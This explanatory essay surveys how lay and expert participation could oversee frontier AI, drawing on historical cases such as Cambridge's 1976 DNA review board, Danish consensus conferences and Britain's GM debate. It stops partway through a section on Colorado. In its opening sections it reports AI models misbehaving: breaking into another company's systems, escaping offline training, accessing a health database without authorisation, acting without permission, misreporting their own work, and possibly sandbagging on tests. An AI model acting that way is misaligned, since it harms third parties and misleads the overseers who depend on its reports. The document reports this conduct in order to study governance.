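# Public participation in the oversight of frontier AI: which forms of lay and expert involvement work

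## What is there to oversee, and what does it mean for participation to work?

Frontier AI usually means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. A handful of companies build them, including OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude. Overseeing these systems means checking the companies' decisions about them and changing the ones that look wrong. Company staff currently do most of the checking, but many people want others to take part. Some want to involve lay participants, meaning members of the public with no professional expertise in the technology. Others want to involve outside experts, who know the technology or its dangers but do not work for the developer.

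How well public participation works depends heavily on which decision it informs. "Oversight of AI" covers at least seven kinds of decision, not all made by the same people.

| Decision | What it settles | Who takes it today |
|---|---|---|
| Default model behaviour | What a model refuses, how it handles contested topics, when it stops to ask permission | The developer, in a behaviour document such as OpenAI's Model Spec or Anthropic's constitution for Claude |
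| Risk thresholds | How dangerous a capability must be before extra safeguards apply | The developer, in its own safety framework |
| Training and pauses | Whether to start, halt or resume training a model, and under what security | The developer |
| Release | Whether a model goes out, when, and to whom | The developer, sometimes after outside evaluators have tested the model |
| Incident response | How to contain a system that has misbehaved, and whom to tell | The developer first, then the organisations it affected and any authority with jurisdiction |
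| Siting of data centres | Where the buildings, power lines and water supply go | Local planning authorities and utility regulators, on a company's application |
| Legislation | Which duties bind every developer | Legislatures, with regulators filling in the detail |

The developer decides the matters in the first five rows, but within limits set by laws on privacy, product safety and, increasingly, AI itself. Those limits still leave companies a lot of choice.

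Risk thresholds are a good example. OpenAI grades its models' dangerous capabilities on its own scale, and in April 2025 it revised the framework behind that scale and downgraded the risk of models persuading or deceiving people. Outside experts quoted in Fortune (2025) disagreed about the change. Oren Etzioni, a former head of the Allen Institute for AI, called the downgrade a mistake because language models were becoming more persuasive. A safety researcher who asked for anonymity thought OpenAI's terms of service could deal with malicious persuasion, which is hard to test for before release. Both may have had a point, but they were speaking to a journalist after OpenAI had already made the change.

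Pauses in training have followed a similar pattern. OpenAI reports that it paused some training for two weeks after the Hugging Face incident of July 2026, in which its models broke into another AI company's systems. On 20 September, a research model that was supposed to train offline reached a public chatbot. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, the monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes, the training run stopped about two and a half hours later, and OpenAI made the episode public on 25 September. ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that the company halted training of its most capable models and restarted it on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began. OpenAI's own AI agents did the security testing before the restart and found real vulnerabilities, which the company then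 patched.

The blog post about the restart came out on 23 October and also contained a substantial new policy. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that the company will not allow internet access during frontier training until it thinks its safeguards are adequate. Outsiders who were waiting for the post before commenting on the terms of the restart were three weeks late.

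### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI's decision not to release its newest model, GPT-6.1 Astra, is recent and well enough documented to serve as a running example. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reported that the company confirmed the decision on Monday 28 September 2026. OpenAI had planned to launch the model in October and, according to *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026), to build it into ChatGPT and the coding tool Codex.

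Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the Wall Street Journal why the company cancelled the model's release. Reporter.gr's *Η OpenAI ακυρώνει την κυκλοφορία νέου μοντέλου τεχνητής νοημοσύνης λόγω ανησυχιών*, a Greek account of that interview, reports that the model was worse than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, in two respects. It was less honest with users about what it had and had not done, and it more often went ahead with tasks without first getting the user's permission, sometimes trying to use outside tools and services where that might be unsafe. It was also less prone to "laziness", the tendency to slack off when a task gets hard. Jain described a trade-off between these changes. A model that keeps going past obstacles gets more work done, but it can also push past obstacles that are there for a reason.

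OpenAI's staff ran the tests, set the standard and made the decision. Rai, Mint and Reporter.gr all describe internal testing, and none mentions an outside evaluator, regulator or user with a say in the outcome, though someone may have had an unreported part. The people who would have used the model had no say, and neither did third parties whose systems an agent might enter without permission. Rai notes, for example, that an experimental OpenAI model had accessed an Australian health system database. Patients and staff of such a system have a stake in how strictly a model keeps to its permissions.

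Outside experts did examine GPT-6.1 Astra's predecessor, GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) lists alignment evaluations, which test whether a model does what people intend, by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, and by Apollo Research, which tests models for deception. OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra better than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorised scope. But Mint reports that AISI found it more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to carry out unauthorised attacks through the software supply chain in simulation. The tests differed, so both results can be true, but a reader who saw only OpenAI's result would have had a more favourable impression of the model. For GPT-6.1 Astra, the public has only OpenAI's result.

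In this case the company's result was unflattering and its decision was cautious. Reporter.gr calls it a rare instance of a major developer giving up a release over safety, and a citizens' panel might well have approved of it. But the same few people could have made the opposite decision on the same evidence, and nobody else would have been in a position to object.

Later events partly bear this out. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November, nearly two months after it scrapped GPT-6.1. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) notes that this was days before Anthropic's stock-market debut. OpenAI published its safety evaluations in the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), dated the same day as the release. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the commentator thezvi, quotes the card's finding that the new models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra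 on most alignment evaluations "but were more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work". That sounds much like one of the two faults that led OpenAI to scrap GPT-6.1, though it may be milder, since the quoted comparison is with GPT-6 Astra and not with GPT-6.1. OpenAI may have had good grounds for stopping one model and releasing the other, but "didn't quite meet the bar" gives outsiders no figure to hold the next model to.

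### Forms of involvement, weakest to strongest

The forms below run roughly in order of the formal power they give to people outside the company.

- In a survey, researchers put fixed questions to a sample of people, who usually get no chance to study the subject first. OpenAI could, for instance, ask a few thousand users how often they want an agent to stop and check with them.
- In an open comment process, anyone may send in views by a deadline. It is cheap, and it suffers badly from self-selection, the bias that arises when those who feel strongly are likelier to take part.
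- A mini-public is a group that organisers draw by lottery (sortition), usually balancing it by age, sex, region and similar traits. Its members learn about an issue, deliberate and report. A citizens' assembly is a mini-public that meets over several days or weekends and writes recommendations. In a Deliberative Poll the members answer the same questionnaire before and after deliberating, and researchers usually compare them with a control group.
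- A stakeholder forum seats people who speak for organised interests such as firms, unions or campaign groups. Whoever lacks an organisation lacks a chair.
- An advisory panel is a standing group, mostly of experts, whom the decision-maker picks and consults repeatedly. Panel members may see confidential material that no assembly would. The decision-maker can also ignore them, or stop calling meetings.
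- A third-party evaluator is an organisation outside the developer that tests its models or examines its safety practices. An embedded evaluator has continuing access to a company's systems, comparable to an employee's. Neither has a vote, but a company that ships a model against an evaluator's published findings has some explaining to do.
- A seat on the board gives an outsider one vote among the people who direct the company. It normally comes with legal duties to the company, which can pull against the public the member is there to represent.
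- With a veto or a binding vote, the decision cannot go ahead unless the outsiders consent. A regulator's power to license a model would be one version, a referendum another.

This ordering owes a lot to Sherry Arnstein, an American policy analyst who had worked on citizen participation in federal urban programmes. In *A Ladder of Citizen Participation* (1969) she set out eight rungs. She classed the bottom two (manipulation and therapy) as non-participation, because officials stage the process to win people's support or correct their attitudes. She called the next three (informing, consultation and placation) tokenism, because people hear and speak, and with placation a few get seats, but officials keep the right to decide. On the top three rungs (partnership, delegated power and citizen control), citizens respectively bargain with officials as equals, hold a majority or a veto, or run the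 programme outright. Arnstein equated participation with citizen power, so she did not consider a process truly participatory unless it redistributed power.

By Arnstein's definitions, surveys and open comment are consultation, and a lone outsider on a company board is close to a textbook case of placation. Evaluators are harder to classify. SecureBio, which tests AI models for biological misuse, has no vote on OpenAI's decisions, but it has handled versions of a model that the public will never see. Arnstein was writing about residents and city halls, where the information gap was much smaller.

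Gene Rowe and Lynn Frewer, in *A Typology of Public Engagement Mechanisms* (2005), instead sorted the forms by the direction in which information flows between the public and the sponsor, the body that commissions the exercise. In public communication, information flows from the sponsor to the public, while in public consultation it flows from the public to the sponsor, with no real dialogue. They kept the word "participation" for exchanges in both directions, where each side may change its mind. OpenAI's announcement about GPT-6.1 Astra and the blog post of 23 October were both communication under this scheme.

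The two schemes can disagree sharply. Arnstein's ladder places a binding referendum near the top, but Rowe and Frewer class it as consultation because voters submit an answer without any dialogue. Rowe and Frewer count a citizens' assembly as full participation even if its report is ignored, which Arnstein would call tokenism.

The political scientist Archon Fung objected in *Varieties of Participation in Complex Governance* (2006) that the ladder combines a measurement of how much power participants have with a judgment that more is better. For some decisions, a consultative role is better. He proposed looking at who takes part and how they talk and decide, as well as how much authority they have. Suppose OpenAI had handed the Astra decision to whichever users turned up for an online vote. That would rank very high on the ladder, but it would give control to an unrepresentative group with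 no access to the test results, many of them impatient for the new model.

Arnstein's defenders reply that organisers find it easy to praise good conversation when it has no effect on decisions. That seems right, and it means that power has to be among the things one measures. But participants can have power without the other things being measured, as they plainly do in the imagined online vote.

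### Five tests

In a 2000 paper, Rowe and Frewer proposed criteria for judging a participation process, including representativeness, early involvement, influence on policy and transparency. For frontier AI, five tests cover most of what people seem to disagree about when they argue over whether participation "works".

Uptake is the extent to which a decision changes because of what participants said. Causation is the hardest part to show, since a company can always credit the public with something it was going to do anyway. The best evidence is a record of what the decision-maker intended beforehand. It also helps if the decision-maker has a duty to respond, meaning it must accept each recommendation or give public reasons for refusing it.

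Quality of judgement depends on whether participants' conclusions rest on accurate information and survive expert criticism and later events, not on whether they agree with the experts. How often an agent should interrupt its user, for example, is partly a question of taste and values. On that part, one can only check whether participants understood the trade-off and heard the case against their own view.

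Representativeness is how closely the participants resemble the people the decision affects, in their views as well as their demographics. Those people are easy to identify for a city budget but not for a model sold across much of the world.

A process is legitimate in the eyes of non-participants if they accept its result as fair, even when they dislike it. Measuring this requires a survey of non-participants. Asking participants whether they were satisfied cannot replace that survey, because nearly everyone else will have seen only a headline about the process or not heard of it at all.

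Follow-up covers whether somebody checks, months after the decision, that the decision-maker did what it promised, and whether the participants can reopen the matter if it did not.

A process can do well on some of these and badly on others, as the testing of GPT-6.2 Astra shows. According to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), the evaluators got access on 26 October and delivered preliminary findings on 30 October. With an outer layer of filters switched off, an early version of the model had refused only 2.1% of requests in one hazardous test, whereas earlier pre-release models had refused all of them. Versions with full production safeguards had refused throughout. After the preliminary findings, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every request. SecureBio delivered its final report on 13 November, four days before the launch.

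This is real but narrow uptake, since a safeguard changed and the launch went ahead. The evidence is SecureBio's own account, but the sequence of events is specific and the retest is hard to explain otherwise. The exercise also does well on quality of judgement about the safeguard. The findings on the model's biological capabilities are less certain, because a second evaluator, Sequitur Research, reached a different conclusion, and thezvi suspects that the model recognised the tests and deliberately underperformed. The exercise scores nothing on representativeness, because a team of biosecurity specialists is not a sample of any wider population. Its legitimacy among non-participants is unknown. Follow-up is partial. SecureBio tested the repaired version before launch and published its account on 2 December, but it reports no commitment from OpenAI to keep the repair in the next model.

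## What happened when lay people helped to oversee earlier technologies?

SecureBio got a safeguard repaired before GPT-6.2 Astra was released, but it had no power to delay the release. Fifty years earlier, the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, first halted recombinant DNA experiments and then asked a group of residents whether the experiments should resume.

### The Cambridge Experimentation Review Board, 1976–77

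In recombinant DNA research, biologists join genetic material from different organisms and usually put it into bacteria, which copy it. In 1976 scientists disagreed about whether such bacteria could escape from a laboratory and make people ill. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of medical research, graded experiments by the physical containment they needed, from P1 for the least dangerous to P4 for the most dangerous.

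Harvard planned a special facility for this research, and a local weekly ran an exposé. According to *Current Opinion*, an account in the activist magazine Science for the People, the council then held two hearings before overflow audiences, on 23 June and 7 July. At the second, it voted 5–4 for a three-month "good faith" moratorium on experiments at the P3 and P4 levels. The Harvard Crimson's *Testing 'God's Law'* reports that the council later extended the moratorium by three months.

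The council also asked for a review board. The letter establishing it (City of Cambridge, 1976) explains how the city manager, James Sullivan, chose its members. Some people had urged him to appoint supporters and opponents of the research along with a few neutral citizens. He refused because he expected the two sides to spend their time trying to win over the neutral members. Others wanted a board of biologists and geneticists. He refused that too because the issue had arisen from a dispute among scientists, and he doubted he could find knowledgeable ones without preconceived views. He instead asked residents "from different walks of life" to serve.

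By current standards this was a poor way to choose a mini-public. Sullivan held no lottery, and he picked well-connected people, including a former mayor, a former city councillor, the head of a structural engineering firm and a nun who was secretary to a hospital's board of directors. The group was also lay only in a loose sense, since the city's health commissioner chaired it and its members included a specialist in infectious diseases and a public health nurse. Cambridge Day reports that none of the members had done biological research, but it counts seven residents, while Sullivan's list has nine names.

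The board's narrow task was to assess whether research at the P3 level in Cambridge might harm public health in the city. It could only advise, but it could hire scientific consultants with Sullivan's approval and request both the designs of P3 laboratories and reports from the biohazard committees of Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). The city also asked the universities to invite the health commissioner to every meeting of those committees and send him the minutes. Cambridge Day reports that the board's members met twice a week for four months and heard both sides, as a jury would.

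In December they agreed unanimously that the research could go ahead under the NIH's guidelines, with some added conditions. The council wrote those conditions into the City of Cambridge's *Ordinance for the Use of Recombinant DNA Molecule Technology* (1977), which it passed 9–0 on 7 February. Every P3 experiment had to use a certified strain of weakened host organism, so that safety did not depend on the laboratory's physical containment alone. Institutions had to test their organisms for resistance to common antibiotics, try to detect any that survived in laboratory workers' intestines, and report unusual illnesses among the workers. Each institution's biohazards committee had to include a community representative approved by the city. The council banned experiments above the P3 level. Violators faced a fine of $200 a day and, more seriously, possible closure of the laboratory.

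George Wald and Matthew Meselson, scientists on opposite sides of the dispute over the research, both told The Harvard Crimson that the board had impressed them (*DNA Eventually*). Their praise is some evidence that the board judged well, because both men could have spotted a serious mistake and at least one of them disliked the board's conclusion.

Cambridge followed up unusually well. The ordinance created a standing committee to review each research proposal and visit the laboratories. When companies became interested in manufacturing with recombinant DNA, the council revived the original board to study that too (McKibben, 1980, *City Committee Will Study Manufacture Using DNA*). The standing committee is still in the city code as the Cambridge Biosafety Committee (City of Cambridge, 2022, *Recombinant DNA Ordinance*).

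### Danish consensus conferences, 1987–2011

Cambridge improvised its board in a few weeks, whereas Denmark, with no particular emergency to prompt it, built an institution to do similar work repeatedly. Its parliament created a temporary technology board in 1986 and replaced it in 1995 with the Danish Board of Technology, a public but independent body, according to the *Comparative Table of Parliamentary TA Institutions* compiled by EPTA, a network of parliamentary technology-assessment offices. The board received an annual subsidy, reported each year to a parliamentary committee and had a legal duty to inform citizens and politicians about new technology.

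The Danish Board of Technology's best-known invention was the consensus conference. Richard Sclove, an American who wanted the United States to adopt the idea, described the procedure in *Town Meetings on Technology* (1996). The board advertised in newspapers for volunteers and picked a panel of about fifteen with a mix of ages, jobs and education. The panel spent two weekends reading background material and choosing its questions. Experts then answered the questions at a public conference lasting several days, where the panel cross-examined them. The panel wrote its report on its own. Experts could correct factual errors but not change the conclusions. The panel then presented the report to an audience that included journalists and, often, members of parliament.

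Participedia, an online collection of participation cases, counts more than 20 of these conferences between 1987 and 2011 and describes the panels as citizens selected by lot. That is hard to reconcile with Sclove's account of recruitment through newspaper advertisements, at least for the earlier conferences. People who answer an advertisement have selected themselves, however carefully the organisers balance the panel afterwards.

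Parliament had no duty to respond to a panel's report, and nobody had to act on it. The board's closeness to parliament only gave panels an audience. Sclove still credits the conferences with some influence on law. His best example is the first conference, held in 1987, on gene technology in industry and farming. The panel opposed genetic modification of animals, and parliament afterwards excluded such modification from the national biotechnology research programme.

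Joss (1998), in *Danish consensus conferences as a model of participatory technology assessment*, tried to measure the conferences' effect more systematically. He combined a postal survey of members of parliament with in-depth interviews and a representative poll on whether the public had heard of the conferences. Few politicians will say that they ignored the citizens, so their answers may overstate the panels' influence, but asking them is better than inferring influence from dates alone. Joss concluded that participation works as a facilitating mechanism, which is a much weaker claim than that the panels set policy.

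The arrangement with parliament was fragile in another way. In late 2011, a year after the board had won an international award for public participation, the Danish parliament abolished it as part of the budget for 2012, despite protests from abroad. Members of the German parliament from every party group had objected in the Bundestag's *Statement for the parliamentary hearing on the possible closure*. Technology-assessment offices across Europe had also protested.

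A non-profit foundation took over the board's name and methods in June 2012. According to EPTA, it expected a turnover of about 9 million kroner (1.2 million euros) a year and had to find outside backers for its projects. Its founders said that outside money must not compromise its independence. But even a scrupulous foundation will struggle to hold a conference on a question that no funder wants to ask. The old board could choose such a question because the state funded it regardless of the topic.

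### GM Nation?, 2003

Britain held its own consensus conference in the 1990s. The Open University's *Achieving public dialogue* notes that participants never had a clear account of how it would inform policy, and that the same confusion arose in 2003, when the government sponsored a much larger exercise.

In 2001 an official advisory commission recommended a public debate on genetically modified (GM) crops. Shoppers were wary after the "mad cow" disease crisis of the 1990s, campaigners had attacked fields where the government was running crop trials, and no GM crop yet had all the approvals it needed for commercial growing. The government agreed to the debate and paired it with a review of the science and another of the economics. Rowe, Horlick-Jones and colleagues (2005), who describe the debate in *Difficulties in evaluating public engagement initiatives*, were its official evaluators.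 They volunteered because the budget had no money for an evaluation.

An independent steering board that included both supporters and opponents of GM crops ran the exercise. The board sensibly began with nine small workshops, eight of them for people who had taken no part in the controversy, so that ordinary people's questions would shape the agenda. The main debate lasted six weeks in June and July 2003 and had three parts.

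- Anyone could attend the open meetings. About 1,000 people came to six large regional ones, and local organisations held more than 600 others. The evaluators pass on an estimate of 20,000 participants in all.
- Anyone could fill in a questionnaire of 13 standard attitude questions, on paper or on the debate's website. The organisers received 36,553.
- Recruiters put together ten "narrow-but-deep" groups, 77 people in total, chosen to reflect the population's demographic mix and to leave out anyone already involved. Each group met twice, two weeks apart. In between, the members looked into GM for themselves and kept diaries. They answered the questionnaire at both meetings.

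People who chose to take part in the British debate on GM crops were more firmly opposed to them than people who were recruited. According to GMWatch's *Most Britons oppose GM crops*, a campaign site's summary of the results, 54% of those who returned questionnaires never wanted GM crops grown in Britain, and 2% found them acceptable in any circumstances. *UK public strongly rejects GM foods* (Coghlan, 2003) reports that observers at the meetings counted five opponents for each person who was neutral or in favour. The recruited groups did not want early commercial growing either, but they favoured delay over a permanent ban and were much less sure of their views. Most of the 77 recruited participants also accepted the idea that GM would help developing countries, which most of the active participants rejected.

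Seventy-seven people are too few to estimate national opinion, so the evaluators commissioned a survey. Pidgeon, Poortinga and colleagues (2005), in *Using surveys in public participation processes for risk decision-making*, compared the open questionnaires with answers to equivalent questions from a representative sample of 1,363 people. They found that the open responses did not fully represent British opinion, which included a lot of ambivalence as well as outright opposition. Ipsos' *GM Food* reports that 36% of those surveyed opposed GM food, 13% supported it and 39% did neither. The 36% can't be subtracted from the 54% because the two figures come from different questions. The wider public was still hardly pro-GM, since 85% in the same survey thought that nobody knew enough about the long-term effects on health. The debate was right about the general direction of public opinion but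 greatly overstated how firm it was.

The steering board also reported that the more people engaged with GM, the harder their attitudes became. Opponents of GM liked this finding, and it counts against the view that the public objects only out of ignorance, but the evidence for it is thin. Over the two weeks, the 77 participants became more worried about most of the risks but also more convinced of some benefits, especially medical ones, so "harder" describes only part of the change. Coghlan adds that many of them relied on second-hand reports, often from interested parties, without checking the original research. There was also no comparison group that had skipped the reading.

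Two psychologists, Scott Campbell and Ellen Townsend, disputed in the journal *Nature* the further claim that the recruited groups showed that the activists were broadly typical of everyone else. The organisers backed down somewhat and said the groups were mainly valuable for showing how views developed.

Margaret Beckett, the environment secretary, announced the government's policy on 9 March 2004, in a statement recorded in Hansard (2004), the official record of parliament. Based on the farm trials, she opposed the GM beet and oilseed rape and accepted a GM maize in principle, with conditions on how farmers grew it. An opposition spokesman, John Whittingdale, read out leaked cabinet committee minutes in which ministers expected the public to dislike the decision. He asked what the debate had been for if 90% of the public were against the crops and the government went ahead anyway. He was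 treating the people who had taken part as if they were the public, which was the error the 77 were there to prevent. Beckett replied that the commission had never intended a referendum. Two months later, Hansard records another minister, Elliot Morley, insisting that the public response "has shaped our response".

Rowe and colleagues judged that the GM debate had only a minor influence, with no clear input into the policy that followed. That seems right. Ministers could point to measures participants had asked for, such as strict regulation and rules to keep GM and ordinary crops apart, but the decisions on individual crops matched the field trial results. *Cautious OK to GM maize but company pulls out*, in Liability Risk and Insurance, records that the company behind the maize then withdrew. Anyone who saw only that the maize wasn't being grown could easily have concluded that the public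 had stopped it.

A parliamentary committee called the GM debate "an opportunity missed" and blamed a lack of funds, according to GMWatch's *Government face GM debate criticism* (2003). Many critics thought the budget of about £500,000 was too small, though the government defended it. More money would have paid for more time and better materials, but it probably would not have given the debate more influence, because the steering board settled its objectives only after the first workshop and the government had never said how the result would affect its decisions.

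### What larger collections of cases add

Three famous cases may be unusual. Researchers have tried to address this with case surveys, in which coders read many published case studies and score each one on a fixed list of variables. The main surveys cover environmental decisions such as clean-ups, permits and water plans.

Thomas Beierle and Jerry Cayford, in *Democracy in Practice* (2002), coded 239 American cases from about thirty years. They scored each one on five outcomes:

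- whether the public's values found their way into the decision
- whether the decision became better in substance
- whether conflict eased
- whether trust in the agency grew
- whether the wider public learned anything

Intensive processes, such as negotiations and long-running advisory committees, scored higher than public meetings and hearings. The agency's responsiveness and the participants' motivation were strongly associated with success. How well people got along beforehand and the type of problem they faced mattered less than one might expect. This is encouraging because organisers can choose a process but can't change past relationships.

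Much of the evidence for intensive participation comes from negotiations, which usually involve stakeholders rather than lay people. A small group can also reach agreement by excluding anyone likely to object, and a coder who then scores the case as "conflict eased" will have counted that exclusion as a success.

The US National Research Council reviewed the field in *Public Participation in Environmental Assessment and Decision Making* (2008). Its panel weighed case studies, case surveys like Beierle and Cayford's, laboratory research on small groups and the experience of practitioners, but did not compute a pooled result. It concluded that participation, when done well, improves the quality and legitimacy of decisions. Doing it well meant, among other things, that the agency had a clear purpose, enough money and staff, good timing and a commitment to use the results. GM Nation? fell short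 on all four. The last condition makes the conclusion a bit circular as evidence that participation influences decisions, because participation only counts as done well if the agency is already committed to using the results.

In *Does Stakeholder Participation Improve Environmental Governance?* (2023), Jens Newig and colleagues coded 305 cases of environmental decision-making from 22 Western democracies and assessed how much environmental protection each resulting plan or decision provided. They distinguished three aspects of participation: how broad a range of people took part, how intensively they communicated, and how much decision-making power they had. Power was a relatively stable predictor of stronger environmental protection. This counts against the worry that handing over power dilutes standards, and it fits Arnstein's view that any measure of participation has to include power.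 It does not show that giving power to ordinary citizens chosen by lottery would have the same effect, because these cases too involve many organised stakeholders.

All of this evidence depends on which cases people chose to write up. Those choices can make one form of participation look better than another if cases are selected differently for each. Suppose 100 negotiations produce 60 successes and 100 hearings produce 30. If researchers publish every success but only half of the failures, the published success rates will be 75% and 46%. Both are too high, but negotiations still correctly come out well ahead. Now suppose the two forms are equally good, with 40 successes each. Enthusiasts for negotiation publish all of its successes and half of its failures, while critics of hearings publish all of the failures and half of the successes. The published rates will then be 57% and 25%, and the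 gap will be due entirely to the choice of what to publish.

So the overall success rates in case surveys deserve little trust. Comparisons between forms of participation deserve more, provided that authors pick their cases in roughly the same way for every form, but nobody knows whether they do. Even if the selection were perfect, the coder would usually still learn about both the process and the outcome from the same author, often someone who helped to run the process. An author who is pleased with the outcome may well remember the discussion as open and the agency as responsive. Having several people code each case shows whether they interpret the author's account in the same way, but not whether the account is too favorable.

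Rowe et al. (2008) complained in *Analysis of a normative framework* that organisers rarely evaluate public engagement and that the evidence is generally poor when they do. *The use of public engagement for technological innovation* (d'Angelo, Deshpande and colleagues, 2021), written for the British government, looked at more recent work and again found few formal evaluations. One of its case studies was Moral Machine, a website that asked people whom a self-driving car should spare in a crash. The site collected 40 million decisions from 233 countries and territories, but they led to no formal outcome.

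### Did participation only work where the authorities already agreed?

The Cambridge board had several advantages that GM Nation? lacked. The moratorium kept the P3 work on hold until the council acted, and the board's question was narrow enough to answer. The board could ask for laboratory designs and hire people to explain them, and it answered with a set of conditions that the council could copy into an ordinance. The Danish panels had time, experts to question and an audience in parliament, but usually no decision was on hold until they reported. The British participants answered broad questions while the government waited for the results of its field trials, which bore directly on the four crops it had to decide about. Legal authority does not explain the difference between the cases, since the British government had ample authority to act.

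A sceptic can offer a simpler explanation for all this, which is that politicians take the public's advice when they already planned to do the same thing, and good design makes no difference. Denmark fits this explanation well. Parliament had passed a restrictive gene technology law in 1986, a year before the first consensus conference, so it was already at least partly receptive to a panel that opposed modifying animals. Britain fits too, because the debate produced conclusions that many ministers did not want to hear, and its influence was minor. Beierle and Cayford's finding about responsive agencies cannot rule out the sceptic's explanation, because an agency that already agrees with the public will look very responsive.

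Cambridge offers stronger evidence that a lay board influenced policy. In July 1976 the council split 5–4 over a temporary halt to recombinant DNA research, and the mayor, Alfred Vellucci, wanted to ban it altogether. The Harvard Crimson's *DNA Is Here to Stay* reports that seven months later all nine councillors, including Vellucci, voted to allow the research under conditions. A regulated go-ahead may always have been the likely compromise, since two powerful universities wanted to proceed and national guidelines were already available. That would explain why the research resumed, but not why the board added conditions to the NIH's rules, such as using weakened organisms in every P3 experiment and monitoring laboratory workers. Nothing suggests that the council had those conditions in mind when it first voted.

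On this evidence, the sceptic is mostly right about whether research goes ahead but wrong about the conditions placed on it. The board never recommended a permanent ban, so we can't know whether the council would have accepted one against the opposition of Harvard and MIT.

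## Do citizens' assemblies and public consultations on AI change policy?

Cambridge's city manager picked his review board by hand, whereas organisers of a mini-public today choose members by lottery and follow a fairly standard procedure. A panel's report supports firmer conclusions when the organisers carry out each step carefully.

### How organisers run a mini-public

1. The organisers invite several thousand people at random, usually by post or phone. Most of them never reply.
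2. Among those who say yes, the organisers hold a second lottery, this time with quotas to balance the panel.
3. The members read a briefing, ideally one that people on opposing sides of the issue have checked. In a Deliberative Poll the first questionnaire comes before the briefing.
4. Experts give evidence and the members question them. Hewitt, Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026), in *DeliberationBench*, describe the experts in a Deliberative Poll as "competing", meaning that the members hear them disagree.
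5. The members discuss the issue in small groups. A facilitator keeps the talkative ones from taking over. In Stanford University's online format software does this job: democracy.community reports that it limits speakers to 45 seconds at a time, nudges quiet members to speak and can step in when people become uncivil.
6. The members decide. A citizens' assembly drafts recommendations and votes on them, often with a threshold well above half. Members of a Deliberative Poll don't need to agree, so they skip the vote and fill in the second questionnaire in private.
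7. An assembly's members write or approve a report, and the organisers deliver it to whoever is supposed to act on it.

Whoever chooses the question and the experts has a lot of influence over the answer, and the lottery does nothing to reduce it.

Step 2 uses quotas because a small random sample can miss a minority group entirely. If a group makes up 5% of the population and the organisers draw 40 people purely at random, each draw has a 95% chance of missing the group, so the chance that all 40 miss it is 0.95⁴⁰, or about 13%. With 150 members, the chance falls to about one in 2,000. A quota would reserve two of the 40 seats for the group, although two people can hardly represent the range of views within it.

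Quotas only balance a panel on the traits that organisers measure. If half of the population is worried about AI, and 4% of the worried accept the invitation but only 2% of everyone else does, two thirds of the volunteers will be worried. The organisers can balance them perfectly by age, sex and region and still end up with a panel that is far more worried than the public. They can also ask about attitudes at sign-up and balance on those, but they have to plan this in advance.

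### Forty Americans on high-risk AI

In October 2023 Baobao Zhang, a political scientist at Syracuse University, and the non-profit Center for New Democratic Processes convened the US Public Assembly on High Risk AI. Brookings, the think tank where Zhang presented it, calls it the first national deliberative event on AI in the United States. The organisers selected 40 residents at random and brought them together by videoconference over eight days. They paid the members, according to the Digital Trade and Data Governance Hub at George Washington University.

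Zhang (2024) writes in *Public Participation is Essential to Decide the Future of AI* that the members came from 21 states and from across the political spectrum. Eight computer scientists and AI ethicists explained how AI systems work and which rules already applied to them. The members then considered four kinds of system, built on people's browsing and search histories, health records, images of faces, and administrative data.

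The members broadly favoured regulation. Most wanted government agencies and courts, not developers, to decide who is accountable when an AI system causes harm. They held users responsible for misuse, but a larger share wanted to hold developers and the organisations that deploy the systems to account. They also agreed that a system that violates people's civil or human rights does serious harm even when its output is technically correct. This last point is a good example of what lay people can add, because an engineer may reasonably treat an accurate prediction as a success.

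The evidence that the members learned anything is weaker. At the end, nearly all of them said they could tell someone what AI is and what it does, but people tend to say that after eight days on a subject, whether or not they could pass a test on it. Zhang's account also doesn't compare them with a control group, so it can't show how much the assembly changed their views.

Zhang reports no government response to the assembly. No agency had asked for its advice, so none had to explain ignoring it. The assembly went well as a trial of the method, but it was barely an attempt to influence policy. Zhang's article urges federal agencies to consider using assemblies in future and two public funding bodies to pay for them.

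### Do people change their minds?

Deliberative Polls give much better evidence on opinion change because they question participants before and after the discussions. *Can deliberation save democracy?* (Bzdek, 2026) describes the best-known American one, America in One Room, which brought 523 people to Dallas in September 2019. Among Republicans, support for forcing undocumented immigrants to return to their home countries fell from 79% to 40%. Among Democrats, support for a government-funded bond for every newborn child fell from 62% to 21% after they discussed what it would cost. Supporters of the two parties moved closer together on 22 of the 26 most partisan proposals.

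Those results are the most striking ones from the most striking poll. Hewitt and colleagues looked at 65 proposals from four Stanford polls, including America in One Room, and found that the average gap between Democrats and Republicans shrank by 0.31 points on a scale from 0 to 10. The effect is statistically significant but small, though about half of the proposals were about chatbots, where there was probably less partisan disagreement to reduce. *The Challenge of Scaling Deliberation* points out that the results that made deliberation famous came from in-person meetings, and short turns on a video call may not have the same effect.

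A big shift in opinion shows that the members took the discussion seriously, but not that their conclusions were right, let alone that anyone in government paid attention to them.

### Colorado: a poll and a working group in the same month

Colorado offers something close to a natural comparison between participation by lay people and by organised interests. In October 2025, Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab held a Deliberative Poll on the state's AI law, and the governor, Jared Polis, set up a working group of organised interests to rewrite the law.

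The 2024 law applied to AI systems that help decide who gets a job, a loan, a home or medical care, so it mostly covered predictive algorithms, not frontier AI. It required developers of these systems, and organisations using them, to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. Businesses objected from the start, and Polis signed it reluctantly. Kiowa County Press reports that the legislature had a compromise at a special session in August 2025, but the technology industry would not accept it and the deal collapsed. The sponsor, Senator Robert Rodriguez, then amended his bill so that it only postponed the law. According to Government Technology, a trade magazine, the start date moved from 1 February to 30 June 2026.

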